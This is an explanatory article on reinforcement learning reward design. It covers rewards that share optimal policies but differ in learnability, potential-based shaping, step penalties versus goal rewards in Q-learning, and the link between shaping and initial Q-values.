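# Rewards with the same optimal behaviour that differ in how hard they are to learn from

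## What it means for two rewards to ask for the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns what to do by trial and error. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and a human designer either writes it by hand or fits it to data. Designers have a good deal of freedom because very different reward functions can make the same behaviour best. It is less clear whether the agent learns that behaviour equally fast from all of them.

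Two reward functions can have the same optimal behaviour but differ in how hard they are to learn from. Suppose an agent must repeatedly press one of two buttons. Under one reward function, the left button gives an average reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the other, left gives 1 and right gives 0.99. Always pressing left is best under both. Individual rewards vary around these averages, by the same amount in both cases, so the agent has to estimate the averages from experience. The error in an average of n noisy rewards shrinks only with the square root of n, so a difference a hundred times smaller takes about ten thousand times as many presses to detect.

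### The terms

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and landing in s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor reduces the value of delayed rewards. A run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has a total value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the total.

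A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows that policy. The Q-value covers the case where the agent takes some particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = the average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

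An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and a near-optimal policy falls short by at most a stated margin. The action gap in a state is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. For the two buttons, the gap is 1 under one reward function and 0.01 under the other.

All of these describe the task, while two further quantities, sample complexity and regret, describe the learning. Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs before its policy is near-optimal. Regret is the reward the agent gives up while learning, which Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, explains as a comparison between what the agent collects during learning and what an optimal policy would have collected over the same time. Theorems about either quantity usually give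 a bound, which guarantees how large the quantity can be, whereas an experiment produces a learning curve for one agent on one task. A smaller bound does not necessarily mean a faster learning curve, or the reverse.

### Three strengths of agreement

Two reward functions can be behaviourally equivalent in increasingly strict senses. In the weakest sense, they have the same optimal policies but may differ in every other way. In a stricter sense, they rank all policies, good and bad, in the same order. In a still stricter sense, the differences in value between policies are also the same up to a common scale, so if one switch between policies gains three times as much as another under one reward function, it also does under the other.

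Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently. For example, in a problem with one state and three actions, a, b and c, one reward function might give the actions rewards of (1, 0.99, 0) and another might give them (1, 0, 0.99). The best policy under both is to choose a every time. Suppose the designer cares about the first reward function but trains the agent on the second, and training ends once the agent is within 0.05 per step of the best policy. The agent may well have settled on c, which is only 0.01 per step below the best under the second reward function but is the worst possible policy under the first.

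With unlimited experience, the agent would eventually find a and the problem would go away, but no real learner has unlimited experience. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies and not just which ones are optimal.

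The same paper describes exactly how much the reward function can vary under the weak condition. To construct a new reward function, a designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state, then chooses rewards such that, in every state, the average of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before and is less than Ψ(s) for all the others. The new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one, and every reward function with those optimal policies can be constructed this way. Ψ is the new optimal value function. The inferior actions can fall below Ψ(s) by any positive amount, so a designer can set each action gap to a million or to a millionth without changing the optimal behaviour.

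Two reward functions that rank policies in the same order may still disagree on the differences in value between them, depending on which policies are ranked. Suppose the rewards for actions a, b and c are (1, 0.99, 0) under one function and (1, 0.3, 0) under another. Both functions rank "always a" first, "always b" second and "always c" third, although b is almost as good as a under the first and much closer to c under the second. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between a and c averages 0.5 per step under both. "Always b" does better than this policy under the first function and worse under the second, so the rankings differ once the coin-tossing policy is included.

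Skalse and Abate prove in general that two reward functions rank all policies alike, including randomised ones, exactly when the expected return under one is a positive multiple of the expected return under the other, plus a constant. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights record how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The weights are the same for both reward functions, and two such sums can order all policies alike only if they are related in this way. The two stronger conditions therefore differ only when the ranking is restricted to deterministic policies.

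Their theorem also lists the three changes to a reward function that keep the ranking, alone or in any combination. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is potential-based shaping, which needs its own derivation. The third, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed.

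Two reward functions can give every policy exactly the same expected value, which is the strictest kind of agreement about behaviour, and still differ in how hard they are to learn from. Redistributing reward between an action's possible outcomes can cause this. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in both cases, and another gives 101 in one case and −99 in the other. The average is 1 under both, so every policy has the same expected value without any rescaling. An agent that estimates the average reward from experience needs one try under the first function, but about a million under the second to bring its typical error down to 0.1.

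The loose class is much larger. In a task with ten states and four actions, for example, a table of average rewards has forty entries. Shaping can change the table in ten independent directions, one per state, and scaling adds an eleventh. If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, and each state has a single best action, all forty entries can change independently by at least a small amount.

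### Adding a potential

Shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards behaviour that the original reward function encourages only after a long delay. Careless shaping can change which behaviour is optimal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a small ring of states. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, each lap earns a positive total reward, and the agent does better to circle forever than to finish. The slides also quote a similar result from a real experiment, in Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting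 point.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign to every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward for a step from s to s′ be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential then usually gains, and one that moves back has to return what it gained. To see that nothing is left over, follow a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with their discounts. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ times [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], which is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The next step cancels Φ(s₂) in the same way, and after n steps all that remains is

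γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero as n grows. The return over the whole run is therefore lower by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

The same sum works from any state, after any first action and under any policy. If Q′ and V′ are the values under the shaped reward, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

All the Q-values in a state fall by that state's potential, so the differences between them, the action gaps, do not change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen remarks. A policy that fell 0.05 short of the best still falls 0.05 short, so the problem with actions b and c above cannot arise here.

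There are conditions. The γ in the extra term must be the γ that the agent uses to discount. The potential must stay fixed during learning; Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shaping signals that change over time, is careful to state the classical guarantee for fixed potentials only. And in tasks that end, final states must have potential zero. Otherwise the run stops while γⁿΦ(sₙ) is still sizeable, and that leftover acts as a real bonus for ending in one place rather than another. (Shaping also has a version for agents that maximise average reward per step without discounting, which Dai uses to study the cost of moving between states.)

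Ng and colleagues showed that differences of potentials are the only safe bonuses unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other bonus will change the optimal policy in some MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has a related result for a fixed set of possible transitions. If a bonus preserves the optimal policies of every reward function it is added to, it must do so when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under zero reward, so every policy must also be optimal under the bonus alone, which means that the bonus gives them all the same expected return. Adding it to any other reward function therefore shifts every policy's return by the same constant and preserves the order of all policies. A change tailored to one reward function, however, can preserve the optimal policies and change the order of the others.

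### What shaping leaves open

The following example shows how shaping can affect learning even though it preserves every gap. An agent can be in room A or room B, and a goal lies beyond B. From A it can go forward to B or stay. From B it can go forward to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or go back to A. Before shaping, all other rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9. The shaping potential is 0.5 at B and zero at A and the goal. The Q-values below assume optimal behaviour after the first action.

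| State and action | Original reward for the step | Original Q-value | Shaped reward for the step | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, forward | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A, stay | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B, forward | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, back | 0 | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.31 |

The action gaps are the same before and after, at 0.09 in A and 0.19 in B. A's optimal value is also still 0.90, but B's has fallen from 1.00 to 0.50, which widens the spread between the two rooms from 0.10 to 0.40. A different potential could have narrowed it. Such changes matter for any learner, or any bound on a learner, that is sensitive to the size of the values being estimated.

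Shaping also changes the rewards the agent receives early on. Under the original reward, an agent in A that has never reached the goal gets 0 whether it goes forward or stays. Under the shaped reward, it gets 0.45 the first time it goes forward. The long-run difference between the two actions is still 0.09, but the agent no longer has to reach the goal by chance before its experience in A favours one action over the other.

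Shaping can go as far as making the immediate difference between actions equal the full long-run gap. This happens if each room's potential equals its optimal value, 0.9 for A and 1 for B, because going forward from A then gives a reward of 0 and staying gives −0.09. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves more generally that, for a reward given only at a goal, suitable shaping makes the gap between actions over any short horizon equal the gap that the original reward function produces only over an infinite one. Setting the potentials to the optimal values requires already knowing those values, in which case a learning agent is unnecessary.

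The theorem holds for bad potentials as well as good ones. If A has a potential of 0.5 and B has a potential of zero, going forward from A gives an immediate reward of −0.5, while staying gives −0.05. Going forward is still optimal, and the gap in A is still 0.09 in its favour, but the first rewards the agent receives favour staying. The agent has to learn enough about B to overcome them. The proof guarantees which policy learning should end up with, but not how long learning takes. For some learners the effect can be described exactly, since Wiewiora (2011) showed that shaping is equivalent to changing their initial Q-values.

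### One yardstick for different rewards

Plotting the reward that each agent collects does not show which of two reward functions agents learn from better. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the curve tenfold with no change in behaviour, and it makes a margin such as "within 0.05 of optimal" ten times stricter. Shaping causes a subtler problem. Experimenters often plot the undiscounted sum of rewards, in which the terms added by shaping do not cancel completely, so part of the difference between two curves may just reflect which states the agents passed through.

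Regret has the same weakness if each agent's regret is measured in the units of its own reward function. An agent that learns nothing can then have lower regret than one that learns. In the two-button example with a thousand presses, an agent that always presses the wrong button has a total regret of 10 if the rewards are 1 and 0.99. An agent that presses the wrong button fifteen times and then never again has a total regret of 15 if the rewards are 1 and 0.

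So the score has to come from outside the reward functions being compared. One option is to train an agent on each of them and evaluate every agent on the original reward, which expresses what the designer wanted. Another is to count correct actions. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) do this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, on the grounds that a reward function with higher numbers across the board is not necessarily better at encouraging the target behaviour. They fix a target policy in advance and count the time steps at which the action with the highest estimated Q-value in the agent's current state matches the target. Because they count the action the agent rates highest, not the one it takes, an exploratory action does not register as an error.

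The two scores can differ sharply. With rewards of (1, 0.99, 0), an agent that always chooses b has no correct actions but collects 99 per cent of the reward available. Counting correct actions treats a nearly optimal action and a disastrous one as equally wrong. Scoring by the original reward weighs each mistake by how much reward it loses, which is usually what a designer wants, but it requires an original reward. Sowerby and colleagues start from a target policy and look for a reward function from which an agent can learn it, so the count of correct actions is the natural choice for them.

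## Paying for the goal or charging for each step

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly can give it a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, or a penalty of 1 for every step until it arrives. Both schemes make the shortest route optimal, but they can differ greatly in how long an agent that starts with no knowledge takes to reach the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the number of steps a standard learning algorithm needs grows at most polynomially with the number of states under the step penalty, but can grow exponentially under the goal reward.

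The two rewards agree very closely. Suppose the agent reaches the goal on step T and the task ends there. With a discount factor γ below 1, the goal reward gives a return of γ^(T−1), and the step penalty gives

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The second return equals the first multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), minus 1/(1 − γ). Both fractions are constant and the first is positive, so the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, even if actions have random outcomes.

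This holds only if both rewards use the same γ. Designers often leave the step penalty undiscounted, which they can't do with the goal reward, because every route to the goal would then have a return of 1. If each action always has the same outcome, the shortest route is still optimal under both rewards. If outcomes are random, the two rewards can favour different routes. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes 2 or 30 with equal probability. The undiscounted step penalty favours the first route, since the second averages 16 steps. The goal reward with γ = 0.9 favours the second, which has an expected return of about 0.47, against 0.39 for the first. Koenig and Liu (2002) study this choice of reward and discount factor in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, for robots that might fall down a staircase and for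 which reaching the goal at all matters more than reaching it quickly.

### The first steps of Q-learning

The algorithm in the 1993 result is one-step Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate of the Q-value of every action in every state, and corrects one entry after each step. The agent takes the action with the highest entry in its current state s, choosing at random if there is a tie. It receives a reward r, sees the next state s′, and replaces the entry for the action it took with

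r + γ × (the highest entry in s′)

Koenig and Simmons assume that actions have fixed outcomes, so the agent doesn't need to average over several tries. All entries start at zero, and those for the goal stay at zero.

In one example task, the agent must make three correct moves in a row. At positions 0, 1 and 2, the correct move advances the agent by one position and the wrong move sends it to position 0. The table shows an unlucky run under the undiscounted step penalty, in which the agent breaks every tie by choosing the wrong move. The last column gives the entries that the same moves would produce under the goal reward.

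| Step | Position | Move | New position | New entry, step penalty | New entry, goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | correct | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | wrong | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | correct | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | correct | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | wrong | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | correct | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | correct | 2 | −1 | 0 |
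| 10 | 2 | correct | goal | −1 | 1 |

Under the goal reward, every entry stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal. Until then, the table doesn't record which moves the agent has tried, so the agent chooses at random on every step. Under the step penalty, a tried move has an entry of −1 or less, while an untried move still has 0. At step 6, for example, the agent in position 1 avoids the wrong move it made at step 3.

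Preferring untried moves isn't enough by itself, though. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, analyses a method that always picks the move it has made least often in the current state. This method can take exponentially many steps on a chain like this one, because it keeps trying wrong moves as often as right ones. Q-learning with the step penalty also takes account of where a move leads. The entry for going back to position 0 gets worse as the entries for moves from position 0 get worse, so the agent soon stops going back.

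### How long a random search takes

Let E(n) be the average number of steps that an agent choosing at random needs for n correct moves in a row. It first needs n − 1 correct moves, which take E(n − 1) steps on average, and then makes one more move. Half the time that move is wrong and the agent starts again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n)

Rearranging gives E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general E(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2. Ten correct moves take 2,046 steps on average, and twenty take about 2.1 million.

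The difficulty depends only partly on the reward function. If a wrong move takes the agent back one position instead of all the way to the start, random search needs n(n + 1) steps on average, which is 110 for ten moves and 420 for twenty. The goal reward is no more informative than before, but mistakes take fewer steps to undo. Koenig proves that random search takes polynomial time on average in any task with fixed outcomes where as many actions lead into each state as lead out of it. This includes ordinary grid worlds, in which the agent can reverse every move, so a designer who tests the two rewards only on a grid may see little difference.

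Small setbacks can also make the search time grow exponentially with distance if they are more common than advances. In another of Koenig's chains, each position between the two ends has two actions that lead one position back and one that leads one position forward. Random search takes 4,062 steps on average to get from one end to the other when they are ten moves apart.

Whitehead (1991) had already shown that Q-learning is exponentially slow when more actions lead away from the goal than towards it. He assumed that all entries start at zero, that the only reward comes on entering the goal, and that the agent can undo every action. He also assumed that the number of actions leading towards the goal is the same in every state, as is the number leading away, except at the outer edge of the task. During the search, the agent's distance from the goal then follows a random walk. If more than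 half of the actions that change the distance increase it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance. If 55 per cent of them increase it, each unit added to the greatest distance eventually multiplies the expected time by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and a hundred added units multiply it by roughly 500 million.

Whitehead thought that many real tasks were like this. A robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress. He concluded that trial and error alone scales badly, and proposed giving the agent a critic to comment on its actions or other agents to watch. His theorem is correct, but it depends on the goal reward and the zero starting values. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*,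 show that changing either one is enough to make the search polynomial, with no critic and no change to the learning rule. (High starting values do the same work as the penalty, for reasons that the next section explains.)

In his thesis, Koenig compared the two rewards on a task of stacking 50 blocks. In one version, putting a block back on the table knocks down the whole stack. The goal reward produces random search, which he calculated would take an average of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps. A search method that makes the same moves as Q-learning with the step penalty took an average of 6,838 steps over 5,000 runs. In the other version, putting a block back leaves the rest of the stack standing, and random search averaged about 5,000 steps, compared with about 640 for the other method. The penalty helps in both versions, but the goal reward is unusable only in the first. Koenig said he knew of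 no real-world task with the layout of his reset chain, although he thought future applications might have it.

### Why the step penalty gives a polynomial bound

The bound comes from adding up all the entries in the Q-table. On each step, the agent replaces the highest entry in s with a number that is 1 below the highest entry in s′. The total therefore changes by −1 plus the difference between the highest entries of the two states. Over a whole run these differences cancel, much as the potentials do in shaping, and the highest entry is zero both at the start of learning and at the goal. The total has therefore fallen by exactly 1 per step. In the ten-step run above, the final entries are −2 and −2 in position 0, −2 and −1 in position 1, and −2 and −1 in position 2, which add up to −10. (Moves that leave the agent in the same state can add some extra steps, but not enough to change the order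 of growth.)

The total can't fall forever, because no entry drops below the true value of its action, which is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal by taking that action and then the shortest route. With N states, that is at most N steps. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, each state has at most N actions and the table has at most N² entries, so the agent must reach the goal within a number of steps of order N³. For the chain with ten correct moves, the same argument gives a bound of fewer than 200 steps, however ties are broken, while random search takes 2,046 on average.

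The proof requires that every action has a fixed outcome, that the agent can tell which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If some actions are duplicates, the cubic bound no longer holds, but the number of steps is still at most on the order of the number of actions times the greatest distance to the goal.

No other algorithm can improve on the cubic rate in every task. *Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, describes a task in which any agent that has to try an action to learn its effect may need (N³ − N)/6 steps. Almost every action in this task leads backwards, and the agent has to walk forward again before it can try the next one. An agent that builds a map as it goes can still do much better on some tasks. In one of the paper's examples, it needs on the order of N² steps, while Q-learning can need on the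 order of N³.

The bound covers only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and the agent may not have found the shortest route by then. The 1993 paper also gives a modified form of Q-learning that finds the shortest routes from all states, with a worst-case bound of the same order.

Random outcomes make learning harder because the agent has to try each action many times to estimate its value. Koenig points out that a run of bad luck can push an action's entry below its true value, after which an agent that always picks the action with the highest entry may never try that one again. In some tasks with random outcomes, even the optimal policy takes exponentially long to reach the goal, so no reward function could make learning fast. The web page *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* starts its history of such bounds with the 1993 paper, followed by Kearns and Singh's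 1998 proof that polynomial learning is possible in a broad class of tasks with random outcomes. Their algorithm explores deliberately, without relying on a step penalty.

### Step penalties on robots

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested step penalties with neural networks instead of tables. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target under three reward functions. The first penalised every step until the arm came almost to rest at the target, which ended the task. The second gave 1 for every step inside the target and 0 for every step outside. The third also gave 1 inside the target, but outside it penalised the agent for its distance from the target, which guided it in.

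These reward functions don't have the same optimal behaviour. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step inside the target has a reason to stay there, but no reason to stop moving within it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the speed of learning the way the theorem does.

Over 30 runs for each reward function, agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the step penalty, which also gave the most variable results. The trained policies ranked in the opposite order, so choosing a reward function by its early learning curve would have been a mistake. Policies trained with the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easier version of the task and about twice as fast on the harder one. On the harder version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the policies trained with it.

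The step penalty worked only when the untrained agent, moving at random, already hit the target fairly often. Vasan and colleagues suggest at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps as a rule of thumb. In Koenig and Simmons's result, by contrast, the step penalty makes learning feasible for an agent whose random search would take exponentially long. A likely reason is that a table changes one entry at a time, whereas lowering a neural network's estimate for one action also tends to lower its estimates for similar actions the agent hasn't tried, so those actions lose their advantage. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues, in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, likewise warn that high starting values can quickly disappear in deep networks, and propose a way to maintain them for actions the agent hasn't tried.

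Designers can raise the hit rate without changing the reward function by adjusting how long the agent may search before they move it to a new starting position. On a Franka robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits in 20,000 steps, while a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. Vasan and colleagues chose limits that met their hit-rate threshold for two robot arms and two wheeled robots, then trained each robot from camera images using only the step penalty. All four learned their tasks in about 1 to 4.5 hours of robot experience. Random movement already found the goal often enough in every case, so these runs show that step penalties are practical on real robots, but not that they can replace a guiding reward where random movement almost never succeeds.

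## Adding a potential for an agent that learns Q-values

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it changes the rewards an agent receives on its first steps. For Q-learning with a table, shaping with a potential has exactly the same effect on learning as adding that potential to the table's initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2011) gives a short proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003.

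Take two agents. The shaped agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the ordinary reward r, and its table starts with entries Q(s, a). The unshaped agent receives only r, but its entries start at Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both take action a in state s and land in s′. Q-learning compares the old entry with the reward plus γ times the highest entry in s′, and corrects a fixed fraction of the error, called the learning rate. The shaped agent's error is

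r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and the unshaped agent's error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression, so both agents change their entry by the same amount. The unshaped agent's entry is therefore still higher by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

The two tables also lead to the same actions. Within a state, every entry in one table differs from the matching entry in the other by the same constant, so any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values makes the same choice. Such rules include greedy, which takes the action with the highest entry; ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise; and softmax, which gives actions with higher entries a higher probability. The equivalence would fail for an agent that stopped exploring once some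 entry passed a fixed threshold. The final state must have potential zero, since the table has no entries there to raise. The proof also holds when actions have random outcomes, and Wiewiora notes that it extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the same kind of error.

In the earlier two-room example, a potential of 0.5 at B gave the agent a reward of 0.45 for its first step from A to B. An unshaped agent whose Q-values for B start at 0.5 receives no reward for that step, but its update still produces 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For tables, Wiewiora therefore advises setting the starting values and leaving the rewards alone. Shaping can make an enormous difference to learning efficiency compared with an unshaped agent that starts from zero. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) further concludes that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, which is true only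 in comparison with an unshaped agent that starts from the potential.

### The optimism in a step penalty

The equivalence explains why a penalty for every step makes Q-learning search so much better than a reward at the goal. Start from a reward of γ/(1 − γ) for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Add a potential of 1/(1 − γ) in every state except the goal, where it is 0. A step between two ordinary states then gives

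γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ) = −1

and the step into the goal gives

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ) = −1

as well. In the first line the term γ/(1 − γ) comes from the potential of the next state, and in the second it is the goal reward. The result is the step penalty.

With γ = 0.95, the goal reward is 19 and the potential is 20. An agent that learns from the step penalty with every Q-value starting at 0 therefore behaves exactly like one that learns from a goal reward of 19 with every Q-value starting at 20. No action is worth more than 19, so the starting values of 20 are all too high. When the agent tries an action that doesn't reach the goal, that action's Q-value drops towards 0.95 × 20 = 19, so untried actions look better, just as they do under the step penalty.

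Dividing all the numbers by 19 changes none of the greedy choices. The step penalty is thus the same as a goal reward of 1 with starting values of 20/19, or about 1.05. For an agent that always takes the highest entry, the whole difference between the two schemes is whether the table starts at 1.05 or at 0. (An undiscounted penalty has no such counterpart, because 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1.)

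*Reward function and initial values* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2006) derives the threshold above which initial Q-values are optimistic. Suppose every step that misses the goal gives the same reward r. The threshold is then r/(1 − γ), the value of collecting r forever, and the first update of an entry moves it towards that number. If entries start above the threshold, the update lowers them and the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. If they start at the threshold, nothing changes and the agent moves at random. If they start below it, the update raises them and the agent prefers whatever it has already done, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". With γ = 0.95, the threshold is 0 when only the goal is rewarded and −20 when each step gives −1, so a table of zeros starts at the threshold in the first case and 20 above it in the second.

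Matignon and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, where a move went in the intended direction only 60 per cent of the time. With a goal reward of 1 and starting values above zero, the mouse found the goal sooner in the first trials than a mouse that started from zero. It then took longer routes for a while because it was still exploring, and this effect grew with the starting values. They left out the runs with negative starting values because the mouse took too long to reach the goal.

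### Directing the search

Ng, Harada and Russell used a step penalty in their shaping experiments, so their agents were already optimistic. Klassen describes the environment as a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and otherwise go in a random direction, so an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average. Ng and colleagues therefore estimated the value of a square as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used either this estimate or half of it as the potential. Agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping, and fastest with the full estimate.

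On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, for example, the start is 18 moves from the goal and its full potential is −22.5. Shaping has the same effect as lowering the initial Q-values at the start from 0 to −22.5 and those near the goal by much less. This speeds up learning here by making the initial values less optimistic. An agent that begins with zeros everywhere has to visit every remote corner to learn that the goal isn't nearby, while one that begins with the estimate can ignore squares that already look worse than its current route. Halving the potential keeps some of the optimism, which is useful if the estimate is too low for some part of the grid.

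In another of their experiments, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed. Because this potential changes only with n, moves between flags earn no extra reward, and each flag earns an extra t/5. It still sped up learning, and a more carefully tuned potential helped further.

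Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-based Shaping in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the task and plans with it. R-max assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to the best possible value, which gives it a polynomial bound on sample complexity even if actions have random outcomes. They replaced that value with the potential, so an insufficiently tried action in state s is valued at Φ(s). They showed that the bound still holds if the potential never underestimates a state's optimal value. Among potentials that meet this condition, lower ones are better because the agent can dismiss more states without exploring them.

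### Matching the potential to the starting values

With a goal reward and a table of zeros, the agent has no spare optimism to trim, and the potential has to supply the direction itself. Whether it succeeds depends on numbers that the shaping theorem ignores, as Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found by examining the first update of each entry. If all entries start at q, the update raises an entry exactly when

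r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)q

A helpful potential raises the Q-values of moves to states with higher potential and lowers the rest, so that the agent repeats a good move after trying it once. The inequality shows that whether this happens depends on r and q as well as on Φ. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 failed to converge in 100,000 steps even with the optimal values as the potential, while agents that started from zero converged quickly.

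They fix this by adding the same number, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state except final ones. This adds b to the reward for each step between non-final states. Choosing b = (1 − γ)q − r cancels r and q from the inequality, leaving γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > 0.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a tabular agent with the repaired potential behaves like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s), which is Matignon and colleagues' threshold plus the original potential. They had recommended starting values of this form nineteen years earlier. For a step penalty of −1, with γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, the shift is −20, which removes exactly the optimism that the penalty had introduced.

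Multiplying the potential by a constant can't achieve the same result. Reaching the goal should raise a Q-value, and ending anywhere else should lower it. Müller and Kudenko show that both conditions hold only if all potentials lie in an interval as wide as the difference between the goal reward and the ordinary reward. That width is 1 for the usual goal reward and zero for a step penalty, because every step then gets the same reward of −1.

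A potential that rises smoothly towards the goal can also penalise moves in the right direction. Suppose the goal is 48 moves away, γ = 0.95, and the potential after k moves in the right direction is k/48. The next move forward earns (0.95 − 0.05k)/48. This is positive for the first 19 moves, zero for the twentieth and negative for later moves until the agent reaches the goal. Standing still or going back would earn less, so the potential still ranks the moves correctly. But untried actions, with entries of zero, now look better than the right one, and the agent has to try them all before it settles on the right move.

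Subtracting 1 from every potential except the goal's makes matters worse, although the potential still ranks the states in the same order. Even a step backwards then earns a positive reward anywhere in the first 28 moves. If the agent tries that step first, its Q-value rises above those of the untried actions, and the agent repeats the mistake. As before, the agent circles because the equivalent starting values are below zero.

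Müller and Kudenko address this with a potential that grows exponentially. If 32^Φ(s) replaces Φ(s), the sign of the shaping reward depends only on how much Φ changes. With γ = 0.95, the reward is positive when Φ increases by more than about 0.015. Each move in the 48-move example increases Φ by about 0.021, so every move towards the goal before the last now gets a positive shaping reward. In a task with continuous positions, some improvements will always be too small to get one.

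In experiments with exponential potentials based on the distance to the goal, agents started with Q-tables filled with −1, 0 or 1. Under the goal reward, agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift b matched the starting values. The other agents showed no improvement. The matching values of b are only −0.05, 0 and 0.05, because the error in each step's reward is small, though it recurs on every step.

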